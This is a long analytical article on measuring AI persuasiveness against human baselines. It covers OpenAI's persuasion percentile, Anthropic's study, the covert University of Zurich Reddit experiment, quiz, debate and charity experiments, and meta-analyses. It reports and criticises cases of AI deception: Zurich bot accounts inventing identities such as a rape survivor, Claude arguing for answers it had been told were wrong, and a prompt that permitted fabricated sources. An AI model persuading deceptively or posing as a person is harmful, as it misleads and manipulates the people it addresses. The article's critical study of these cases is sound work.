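The choice of human replies can change the score a lot. If the evaluators in the invented example wanted only persuasive human replies and discarded those graded 1 or 2, the model's half-credit score would fall from 76 to 64, even though its own replies stayed the same.

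Two models' scores against the human pool also don't reliably show which model would win a direct contest. Brunner illustrates the problem with three dice. The first has the faces 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7, the second 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and the third 1, 2, 2, 8, 8 and 9. Counting a tie as half a win, the first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 57% of the time. Similarly, one model could usually beat the human replies, and the human replies could usually beat a second model, yet the second model could usually beat the first. Such cycles may be rare in practice, but only a direct comparison can rule one out.

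The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A win by one grade counts as much as a win by four. In the conversation example, the win rate would still be 61% if the model's advantage were 0.08 points and the standard deviation 0.2. If every human message moved people by 1 point and every model message moved them by 1.1, the model would score 100, although the extra tenth of a point would hardly matter.

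Converting the score to d doesn't solve this problem, because d measures the gap relative to the spread. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.8 is "large", but that corresponds to a score of only 71, which most of OpenAI's models would easily exceed. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls such benchmarks arbitrary and notes that small effects can have large consequences, for example if a d of 0.1 meant fewer suicides.

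One good reason to use only the order of the grades is that nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 on a persuasiveness scale is as big as the step from 4 to 5. Ho and Reardon make a similar case for school tests, where a reasonable rescaling of the marks can change the differences between averages. The probability of superiority stays the same as long as the rescaling keeps the order. However, the order of the grades doesn't measure how many people's minds a message would change.

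The score becomes less informative as it approaches 100. Assuming normal distributions, going from 50 to 54 takes an improvement of 0.14 standard deviations, while going from 95 to 99 takes nearly one. Once a model wins every pair, further improvement doesn't change its score.

On a five-point scale, the highest possible score can be well below 100. In the invented example, 10% of human replies have a 5. Even a model that got a 5 every time would only tie with those, so it would score 95 with half credit for ties and 90 without. The o1 card does not include the share of human replies that got the top grade. If that share was 10% or more (or 5% or more without credit for ties), no model could have crossed OpenAI's threshold for superhuman performance, however persuasive it was, and the finding that none did was uninformative.

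### How precise is the score?

A different sample of replies would have given a somewhat different score. If the ratings are independent and never tie, the variance of the estimate is at most

P(1 − P) / min(n_M, n_H),

a classical limit that *How Wrong Can a Rank-Based Sample-Size Calculation Be?* (2026) traces to Birnbaum and Klose. With about 430 ratings for the model's replies and as many for the human ones, as in an even split of OpenAI's evaluations, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of a score of 82 is at most √(0.82 × 0.18 / 430), or 1.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends at most about 3.6 points either way.

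Real ratings are rarely independent. Several replies may answer the same post, and some posts are easier to argue against than others. One person may also grade dozens of replies, and some graders are generous. A hundred ratings of replies about wearing shoes in the house contain much less information about persuasion in general than a hundred ratings on a hundred topics.

Ordinary AI benchmarks have the same problem when many questions refer to one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recalculated the standard errors of three such tests to account for the grouping. The standard error rose from 0.46 to 0.51 points on one reading test and from 0.44 to 1.34 on another. In the extreme case, where all the scores in a group rise and fall together, each group counts as a single observation. If 430 ratings came from 43 posts and behaved like this, the margin of error would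 grow from 3.6 points to more than 11, and the range around a score of 82 would run from about 70 to 93.

One common way to estimate the uncertainty is the bootstrap, which Ruscio and Gera recommend for this statistic. The analyst draws a random sample from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the score varies. With grouped data, the analyst should draw whole groups rather than single ratings, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. For a Reddit test, this means drawing a post together with all its replies and ratings.

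Drawing whole posts still doesn't account for graders who rate replies to many different posts. Radiology studies have long had this problem, because several radiologists often read the same scans. One of the models in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* treats readers and cases as random samples, so that the margin of error covers other readers and cases. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar for conversations, using a model with separate terms for differences between persuaders and between persuadees.

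Shared posts can also be an advantage because evaluators can compare human and model replies to the same post, so an easy topic helps both sides equally. Miller recommends paired comparison for models that answer the same questions, because it usually reduces the uncertainty without requiring more data. But comparing replies within each post can produce a different score from comparing them across the whole pool, so evaluators need to state which method they used.

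### What a report should state

Other areas of AI testing already have rules for reporting comparisons with humans. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what conditions they worked under, and how their test differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that three reports on leading models from spring 2025 differed noticeably from the standard.

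For a persuasion percentile, readers would need to know:

- who wrote the human replies, how the evaluators selected them, and whether the writers had the same task and length limit as the model;
- how many posts, writers, replies and graders there were, and how many graders rated each reply;
- whether each pair of replies answered the same post;
- how ties counted;
- a confidence interval that allows for shared posts and graders;
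- the average for each human writer, if the developer wants to claim that the model is more persuasive than a given share of *people*.

OpenAI did not publish the percentage of human replies and of each model's replies that got each grade from 1 to 5. Those figures would have been the most useful addition and among the easiest to provide. With them, anyone could have worked out the score under each treatment of ties, the gap between the average grades, and the highest score a perfect model could have reached.

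## Does a high persuasiveness rating mean that minds change?

Even with those figures, OpenAI's percentile would measure only how persuasive the replies seemed to graders. Researchers in health communication have long asked whether messages that seem persuasive actually persuade, because campaign designers face this question whenever they choose between two drafts of an advertisement.

### Ratings against results

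Testing every draft on a large audience is expensive, so designers often ask people in the target audience how convincing they find each one. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, supports this practice. It pooled earlier results and found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes, after correcting for imprecise measurement.

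The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe argues in *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) that such correlations cannot answer the question, because they compare people, whereas a message designer needs to compare messages. Invented results for two anti-smoking messages illustrate the problem. Equal numbers of sceptical and sympathetic readers rate each message from 1 to 5 and then give their attitude to quitting from 0 to 100.

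| | Sceptics: rating, attitude | Sympathisers: rating, attitude | Average rating | Average attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 3, 40 | 5, 80 | 4 | 60 |
| Message B | 2, 50 | 4, 90 | 3 | 70 |

Across all readers, ratings and attitudes have a correlation of 0.76, mostly because readers who already oppose smoking like any anti-smoking message. But message B gets better results than message A despite its lower ratings, so a designer who relied on the ratings would choose the less effective message.

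Some evidence does link perceived effectiveness to persuasion. In two surveys of about 200 people each, *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* found that the data better fitted the idea that judging a message effective leads people to accept it than the reverse. But this finding concerns a reader's own judgment of a message, and it doesn't show that the higher-rated of two messages would also persuade more. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* describes the debate as ongoing.

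Measured attitudes have been a better guide to behaviour. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* summarises another of O'Keefe's reviews, which covered 317 studies that each compared two messages. In 49 of 60 possible comparisons, the message that did better on attitudes also did better on behaviour. For intentions, the figure was 102 of 109. But in the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, attitude change and signatures were practically unrelated.

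OpenAI's graders were further removed from persuasion than the readers in campaign research, because nobody was trying to change the graders' minds. A grader may already have disagreed with the post, and can rate a reply highly without changing their own view.

The same argument can also persuade one reader and not another. In one discussion on r/ChangeMyView, a user proposed higher pay for teachers of subjects that are hard to staff. Someone replied that English teachers would come to resent physics teachers. One reader awarded that reply a delta, while another dismissed it as a description of a toxic English teacher.

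Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 18,000 discussions from the forum's early years in *Winning Arguments*. Replies that used different words from the post they answered tended to win a delta more often. In a pilot study, people who were shown pairs of posts did no better than guessing when they judged which author was open to persuasion. That is a different task from grading replies, but it suggests that strangers know little about what will change a poster's mind.

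### Anthropic's before-and-after test

Anthropic avoided this problem in its April 2024 study by asking the persuadees themselves. It chose 28 topics on which it expected few people to have hardened views, such as online content moderation, and wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each. Three people wrote arguments for each of the 56 claims. The Claude models wrote theirs under four prompts, which asked for:

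- a compelling case for a doubtful reader;
- the rhetoric of an expert persuader;
- logical reasoning;
- the most convincing argument possible, with permission to invent facts and sources.

Participants rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read one argument for it and rated the claim again. Three people did this for each argument, and Anthropic averaged the changes in their ratings. In all, 3,832 people took part.

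Newer models moved people more. Among the small, fast models, Claude 3 Haiku beat Claude Instant 1.2, and among the larger ones, each generation beat the one before, up to Claude 3 Opus. The human arguments had the highest average, but their lead over Opus was not statistically significant, and Anthropic concluded that Opus was roughly as persuasive as the human writers. That conclusion is a little generous, since the study could have missed a real difference. Most participants changed their answer by one point or not at all, which made it hard to tell two good arguments apart. Anthropic suspected that people were reluctant to move far from their first answer.

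Anthropic's headline scores are averages across the four prompts, and the prompt that allowed fabrication was the most persuasive overall. A dishonest campaigner would use that prompt every time, so the average understates what they could have achieved with the same model.

Anthropic listed other limits. Participants read a single English-language argument on topics chosen mainly for Americans, no condition let a person edit the model's text, and nobody checked what participants did afterwards. The models are also long out of date, but one result is still relevant to newer tests. When Anthropic used models in place of the human participants, the models' scores did not correlate well with the human results. Anthropic thought the models might favour their own arguments or agree too readily.

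### The University of Zurich experiment

Anthropic's participants knew that they were in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich instead ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling its members. Their unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the results and argues that paid participants who know they are being observed may not behave as people do in ordinary discussions.

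The software first skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community style:** a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after extra training on comments that had won deltas.

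In the first two conditions, a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies. Each post got 16 candidate replies, and a judge model picked the winner in a knockout tournament. Anthropic had had poor results with this kind of judge, but a poor judge would only have made the AI replies less persuasive than they could have been. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

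Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them from other users, while the other 13 remained in use. The researchers wrote in their draft that users never raised concerns that the comments came from AI. This may be true of the forum's members, but Reddit had evidently found something suspicious about most of the accounts.

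The draft covers replies to 1,061 posts, of which the researchers analysed 478. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a higher final total of 1,783 AI comments.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
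| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community style | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The gap between personalised and generic replies is well within the range of chance, so the experiment gives no real evidence that profiling the posters helped. The community-style replies did worse than both, which may be because of the model's extra training or because they came from one model instead of three.

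### How the AI reached the 99th percentile

To calculate the percentiles, the researchers took every user who had posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. They ranked these users by the share of their comments that had won a delta, then found where each AI condition's average would fall. "Experts" were users who had also collected at least 30 deltas before that year began. The researchers wrote that the personalised replies were approaching thresholds that experts link to existential risks from AI.

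Unlike OpenAI's score, this one ranks people by their averages, which makes a large difference. Pairing random personalised replies with random human ones and counting ties as half would give the AI a score of only about 58, because in four out of five pairs neither reply would have earned a delta.

The ranking is also less precise than its decimal places would normally indicate. The confidence interval for the personalised replies extends down to a rate of 13%, which would fall somewhere between the 89th and 99th percentiles of all users, and between the 75th and 97th of the experts.

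The Zurich researchers randomly assigned posts to AI conditions, but they did not randomize whether a human or an AI replied. Human users choose what to answer and when, and early replies have an advantage. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. The Zurich researchers wrote that their results held after adjusting for response time, but they gave no figures for this. The AI also skipped posts about recent news, while the human replies may have included answers to such posts.

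Missing posts are a bigger concern. The researchers excluded 583 of their 1,061 posts (55%) because they had disappeared from the forum. The forum requires posters to engage with their challengers, so moderators may well have removed posts whose authors had lost interest, and such authors rarely award deltas. In the worst case for the AI, none of the missing posts would have produced a delta, and the rate for personalised replies would fall to about 8% if those posts were spread evenly across the conditions. That is still three times the human rate, but lower than the 9% that put the community-style replies at the 89th percentile of users and the 75th of experts. The comparison would be fairer if the human figures also left out deleted posts, but the researchers did not specify whether those figures do.

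A delta is also a loose measure of persuasion. A poster can award one for a partial change of view, or for a consideration they had overlooked, and nobody asks them to rate their opinion before and after. Other users can award deltas too. Tan and colleagues counted only those from the original poster, while the Zurich researchers counted a delta for a human reply if one appeared anywhere in the thread below it, which probably favours the humans. Every poster on the forum has volunteered to hear the other side, so even an accurate delta rate would be weak evidence about people who haven't. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, adds that the Zurich study had no controls for bots and trolls among the users.

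The AI also had an advantage that honest users lack, because it could invent a life story to suit each post. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third that said it worked at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the AI comments and found that 42.9% claimed an identity in the first person. A language model labelled the comments, and the two researchers found no systematic errors in the 100 examples they checked. Human users can lie about themselves too, but the AI's percentile may partly reflect false personal claims that most people would have scruples about making.

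Casual commenters are a bigger problem for the headline comparison than for the percentile. The researchers' statement that AI did three to six times better is based on the 2.7% human rate, which pools direct replies from everybody, including people who comment once and never return. The percentile excludes anyone with fewer than 30 comments in the year. The expert group is harder to interpret, because a user who won deltas at the average rate would collect 30 after about 1,100 comments, so some of these experts may simply be prolific.

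The AI replies probably earned deltas several times as often as the typical human reply, since a large gap remains even under worst-case assumptions about the missing posts. The evidence that the AI ranked in the top 1% or 2% of users is much weaker.

### The ethics dispute

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and informed the members on 26 April, in the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025). The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They objected that the researchers had profiled and manipulated people who came to talk to other humans, and had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. They wanted the university to prevent publication,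 arguing that it would encourage others to experiment on communities without consent.

The researchers answered that the study would have been impossible if users had known about it, because malicious actors don't announce themselves and an experiment with informed participants can't show how people respond to them. They also pointed out that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views, and that a researcher had reviewed every comment. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but thought the subject was important enough to justify breaking them.

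Critics outside the forum focused on consent and trust. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members suspected one another of being bots. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research, but that informed consent supports respect for people and their autonomy.

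The moderators' weakest argument is that the experiment was unnecessary. They pointed to OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on anyone. But OpenAI's graders could not show whether a poster would change their mind, which was the question in Zurich. The researchers had a reason to hide that a machine wrote the replies, but that reason does not cover posing as a rape survivor. It also does not explain why they falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent. 404 Media published that prompt in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

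The university's position shifted. Its ethics committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing such important findings would be disproportionate. Once the story became public, it announced an investigation and a stricter review process that would involve online communities beforehand.

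Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit also increased its efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

Within days of the disclosure, the researchers decided not to publish. They apologised again and said they had permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported. The draft is no longer available at its original link, but Retraction Watch kept a copy. Reddit also allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed analysed. The archive doesn't show which condition or model produced each comment, so outsiders can't use it to recalculate the three delta rates or check whether the invented identities were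 more common in the conditions that did best.

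## Are models more persuasive than ordinary people?

Unlike the Zurich experiment, several other experiments randomly assign whether a human or an AI responds, with ordinary people as the human baseline. Their results range from no difference to a clear advantage for the model. The advantage appears mostly with newer models, but the newer experiments also changed the task, the format and the participants.

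### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5: written messages

The oldest models in these comparisons roughly matched ordinary people in persuasiveness. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, showed Americans short messages about policies such as a public smoking ban or an assault weapons ban. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 shifted support slightly, and messages by laypeople, included in two of the experiments, worked about as well. The researchers thought political consultants or professional campaigners might do better than both the models and the laypeople.

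### GPT-4 in timed debates

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion in live debates rather than through messages. They matched 900 people in the United States with either another person or GPT-4 to debate questions such as whether the country should ban fossil fuels. Some of the human and AI opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. According to EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, an account of an early version of the study, the debates followed a simplified form of competitive academic debating. Participants stated how far they agreed with the proposition before and after the debate.

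GPT-4 given personal data raised the odds of higher agreement after the debate by 81.2% compared with human opponents (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81% rise in the odds is a smaller rise in the chance. For example, if 30% of people would agree with a proposition after debating a human (odds of 0.43), 44% would agree after debating GPT-4 (odds of 0.78).

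Salvi and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time. This matches the odds of 1.812 to 1, since 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644, and the confidence interval converts to 56% to 72%. The 64.4% excludes pairs in which the human and the AI were equally persuasive, and such ties are common on a five-point scale. If 40% of pairs tied, for example, GPT-4 would win 39% of all pairs and lose 21%, and its score with half credit for ties would be 59.

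The journal's publisher misstated this result in a press release, which Scimex reproduces in *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* The release correctly states that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time, but elsewhere it describes GPT-4 as "64.4% more persuasive" than humans. A model no better than a human would score 50% on this measure, so GPT-4 scored 14 points above that baseline.

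Without personal data, GPT-4 was statistically indistinguishable from the human debaters. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) estimates that access to the data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The original article had reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. Dividing the odds ratio for GPT-4 with personal data against humans (1.812) by the ratio for GPT-4 with the data against without it (1.487) puts the odds for GPT-4 without the data about 22% above those for humans. GPT-4 may therefore have had a modest lead without the data, and the data may have added to it, but the groups were too small to separate the two effects.

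The correction matters because the study became known as evidence for AI microtargeting, or tailoring messages to one person's profile. Robert West, a co-author, told EPFL that the early results were "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", a reference to the firm that used Facebook data for political campaigns. The Zurich experiment did not find a clear benefit from profiling either. Salvi and colleagues' human debaters also gained little from the personal data they received.

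### Claude and DeepSeek against paid persuaders

The human persuaders in Liu and colleagues' quiz had money at stake, which makes them a stronger baseline. An early version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The latest title adds "When" and "Why", and the findings justify the more careful wording.

The first experiment assigned 354 quiz takers to a human persuader, 354 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 180 to take the quiz alone. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer (truthful persuasion) or the wrong one (deceptive persuasion). Quiz takers knew that their persuader might be a human or an AI and that the advice might not help them.

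| | Quiz alone | With a human | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a truthful persuader | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Followed a deceptive persuader | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Correct answers, truthful persuasion | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers, deceptive persuasion | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Over all questions, people followed Claude 67.5% of the time and humans 59.9% of the time, a gap of 7.6 points with an interval from 4.7 to 10.6. The accuracy figures are the better guide to what the persuaders achieved, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70% right. Truthful humans added 7.8 points to that and truthful Claude added 12.2. Deceptive humans took away 7.8 points and deceptive Claude took away 15.1, nearly twice as much. (With two options, following a truthful persuader and answering correctly ought to be the same thing. The figures differ somewhat, perhaps because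 the forecasts concerned events that had not happened yet.)

These results don't show that Claude is better at misleading people than at informing them because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, accuracy started at 70% and so could rise by at most 30 points but fall by as much as 70. Claude's deceptive arguments also succeeded less than half the time. Still, its safety training did not stop it from arguing for answers it had been told were wrong.

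Claude's lead is modest when expressed as a probability of superiority. The rate at which quiz takers followed their persuader had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Assuming normal distributions, a random quiz taker paired with Claude would therefore have a higher rate than a random one paired with a human in about 61% of comparisons.

In a follow-up experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model. The experiment had no human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment, using the two question types common to both. People followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and humans 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek's lead was statistically significant only for deceptive persuasion, at 34.7% against 28.2%. Even that lead might reflect differences between the quiz takers in the two experiments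 rather than between the persuaders. The comparison with people who took the quiz alone is more reliable, because the follow-up experiment randomly assigned participants to take the quiz alone or with DeepSeek. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when persuading truthfully and lowered it by 17.5 points when persuading deceptively.

### Why the models' lead shrank

Claude led the human persuaders by about 13 points on the first question. Its success rate then fell by about one point per question while the humans' stayed level, so its lead had shrunk to about four points by the tenth question. DeepSeek started about seven points ahead and had lost its lead by the end.

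Liu and colleagues' best explanation is that people noticed when a model was wrong. Claude's success at deceptive persuasion fell by 1.6 points per question, but its success at truthful persuasion did not decline significantly. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Compliance with Claude was 72.6% before such an episode and 60.5% after it. With human persuaders, compliance barely changed (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

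This analysis was exploratory, and people who know more are more likely to catch an error and less likely to need advice. But the same would apply to people who caught a human persuader's error, and their compliance hardly changed. Perhaps people expect another person to get some questions wrong, but stop trusting a model that sounds confident after one bad answer.

Another explanation is that readers grew tired of the models' style. A separate language model counted 5.3 repeated rhetorical features per conversation for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for humans. Readers may come to recognise the pattern as a sales technique. But that alone would not explain why Claude's truthful arguments remained persuasive, since they presumably had the same style.

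Confident wording may have helped the models at first and hurt them later. Claude used words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely" more often, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. In the researchers' statistical model, this accounts for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead. However, the researchers did not randomise the wording, so the link may not be causal, and DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but persuaded fewer people.

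Ten questions in one sitting is a short interaction, but the decline is still a reason not to extrapolate from a single conversation, particularly when the persuader has to lie half the time. A political chatbot might keep its credibility for longer if its errors are harder to check than trivia answers.

### GPT-4.5 and ten cents for charity

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, again tested short written messages, but with a newer model and real money. In two experiments, participants saw six Twitter-style posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. They could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three, all within 280 characters. Participants did not know which were which.

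For each source, one post was generic, one was personalised and one was falsely personalised. The researchers sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. For example, an older, religious, conservative man would see a personalised post written for people like him and a falsely personalised post written for young, secular, left-leaning women.

The human writers in the first experiment were 16 students and graduates with training in behavioural science. For the second, Caffier and colleagues kept the same AI posts but recruited 164 members of the American public to write personalised appeals for their own demographic group. The researchers promised $10 to the writers of the ten most effective posts.

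| | Experiment 1: trained writers | Experiment 2: lay writers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 658 | 642 |
| Share of the bonus per AI post | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Share of the bonus per human post | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| AI posts' share of all money donated | 52.7% | 55.3% |

The AI posts did better in both experiments, but the amounts are tiny. Across three posts each, GPT-4.5's lead over the lay writers comes to less than one cent per participant. The design is a larger problem, because every participant saw both kinds of appeal and divided the same ten cents among them. The experiments therefore show which posts get a larger share of a fixed sum, not whether AI posts would make people give more in total. For a charity competing with others in a social media feed, that share may matter most.

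The lay writers could win a cash prize and knew their audience first-hand, yet they trailed GPT-4.5 by more than the trained writers had. Caffier and colleagues suspect that the trained writers were simply better at writing. Neither group included professional fundraisers.

Personalised posts raised no more than generic ones in the first experiment, but in the second they raised 13.7% of the bonus per post, compared with 11.1% for generic posts. The donation gain from personalisation did not differ significantly between AI and human posts in either experiment, so these results don't show the special skill at using personal data that has been attributed to GPT-4. When the profile was wrong, readers rated the AI posts as less persuasive than generic AI posts, whereas the human posts' ratings barely changed. This may be because GPT-4.5 followed the profile more closely, so its posts suited the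 actual readers less well.

### What the pooled studies found

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pools results into a single estimate from seven studies that directly compared language models with human persuaders. The studies include 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. The researchers selected them from 112 unique records found in five databases up to 22 May 2025. They excluded four other papers whose authors did not supply the necessary statistics.

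The studies measured persuasion on different scales, so Hölbling and colleagues converted every result into Hedges' g. This is almost the same as Cohen's d, but with a correction for small samples. A positive g means that the model was more persuasive. The pooled estimate in the version that Hölbling and colleagues published in December 2025 is

g = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

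That is nearly a draw. If the distributions are normal, it corresponds to a probability of superiority of about 51%, with an interval from 49% to 53%.

The interval describes the average effect, but results varied between studies. Hölbling and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that each study has its own true effect and estimates the mean of those effects. They estimated that 76% of the variation between results (the I² statistic) came from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. This suggests that the average is zero because models were more persuasive than humans in some studies and less persuasive in others, not because the two were equally persuasive in every study.

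Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the language model, the format (a single message or a conversation) or the subject explained why AI was more persuasive than humans in some studies and less persuasive in others. None made a significant difference on its own, but all three did when combined in one statistical model, which explained 82% of the variation between studies. In that analysis, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation, and better on health than on politics. GPT-4 did better than Claude, and GPT-3 did better than GPT-4.

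Hölbling and colleagues warn that this may be overfitting, which happens when a statistical model has so many adjustable parts that it can match nearly any data. The list of studies seems to justify a stronger warning.

| Subject | Model | Format | Outcome | Comparisons | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversation | Answers chosen | 1 | 708 |
| Politics | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversation | Attitudes | 2 | 8,411 |
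| Political debates | GPT-4 | Conversation | Attitudes | 2 | 600 |
| Health stories | GPT-4 | Message | Policy support, intentions | 2 | 734 |
| Propaganda | GPT-3 | Message | Agreement | 1 | 4,116 |
| Vaccination | GPT-3 | Message | Rated effectiveness | 2 | 1,245 |
| Policy issues | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | Message | Policy support | 2 | 1,608 |

Hölbling and colleagues grouped GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 together, which leaves only seven combinations of language model, format and subject among the 12 comparisons, one for each study. Their combined statistical model uses six parameters to fit these seven combinations, so it was almost certain to explain most of the variation.

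The individual findings are no more reliable. No study tested conversations about health, so the model's estimate for them is an extrapolation. GPT-3's apparent advantage over GPT-4 comes from comparing a study of vaccination messages with a study of health stories. People rated how effective the messages seemed in the first study but reported their own views and intentions in the second, so the comparison is a poor basis for choosing a chatbot.

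A later reanalysis shows how unstable these results are. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that searches the literature, extracts the numbers and runs the meta-analysis by itself. When given the same topic in July 2026, the agents produced a pooled estimate of g = 0.14 (interval 0.06 to 0.23) in favour of language models, in a run that took about half an hour and cost $1.50. The estimates were higher for newer models, rising from 0.07 for GPT-3 and 0.17 for GPT-3.5 to 0.28 for DeepSeek v3 and 0.39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the differences between models narrowly missed statistical significance. Language models did better in politics (0.18) than in health (−0.02), the reverse of the earlier ranking.

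This doesn't show that models overtook people in the meantime, because most of the studies were the same. The agents' list appears to contain the three experiments by Bai and colleagues twice, under two titles, which would account for six of the 20 estimates. It also includes a study of which messages people prefer, which the lead author of the first meta-analysis judged irrelevant. The agents' question allowed comparisons with any control message that was not from a language model, even if no human was trying to persuade. The estimates for Claude and DeepSeek all come from Liu and colleagues' quiz. The two meta-analyses are mainly useful here for showing that a few decisions about what to include can change the result from a draw to an advantage for AI.

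### Why the results conflict

One possible reason the average is not higher is the age of the models. Five of Hölbling and colleagues' 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model in the set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025. Anthropic's test had found that each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last, so an average over old models should understate what current ones can do. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the early ones favoured humans and the later ones raised the average to zero. But the later studies also used more conversations, and in the experiments with lay people, newer models did not always have the larger lead. GPT-4.5 was only slightly ahead of lay writers, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly beat people who were paid to win.

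The format may explain that. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. Someone typing against the clock cannot produce a full paragraph of reasons, but a model can. The charity appeals removed this advantage because everyone had the same 280-character limit and the writers could polish their posts beforehand. Seven of the 12 pooled comparisons also used single messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues showed that models are more persuasive in conversation than in a short message, but humans can also answer objections in conversation, so this would put models ahead only if they gained more from the format than humans do. They may do so by writing more. When Liu and colleagues analysed several features of the language together, length accounted for nearly five points of Claude's lead, more than any other feature, but the estimate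 was too imprecise to rule out chance.

The human baselines differed even more. The humans in Hölbling and colleagues' analysis include lay writers, debaters with no reward for winning, and quiz partners who earned money for success. Nearly half of the participants came from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, in which the human baseline was campaign advertising. A random-effects average gives such a large study less weight than its size suggests, but a finding that a model only matches professional advertising still pulls the estimate towards zero. Such a finding is little evidence of whether the model would beat the average person in an argument.

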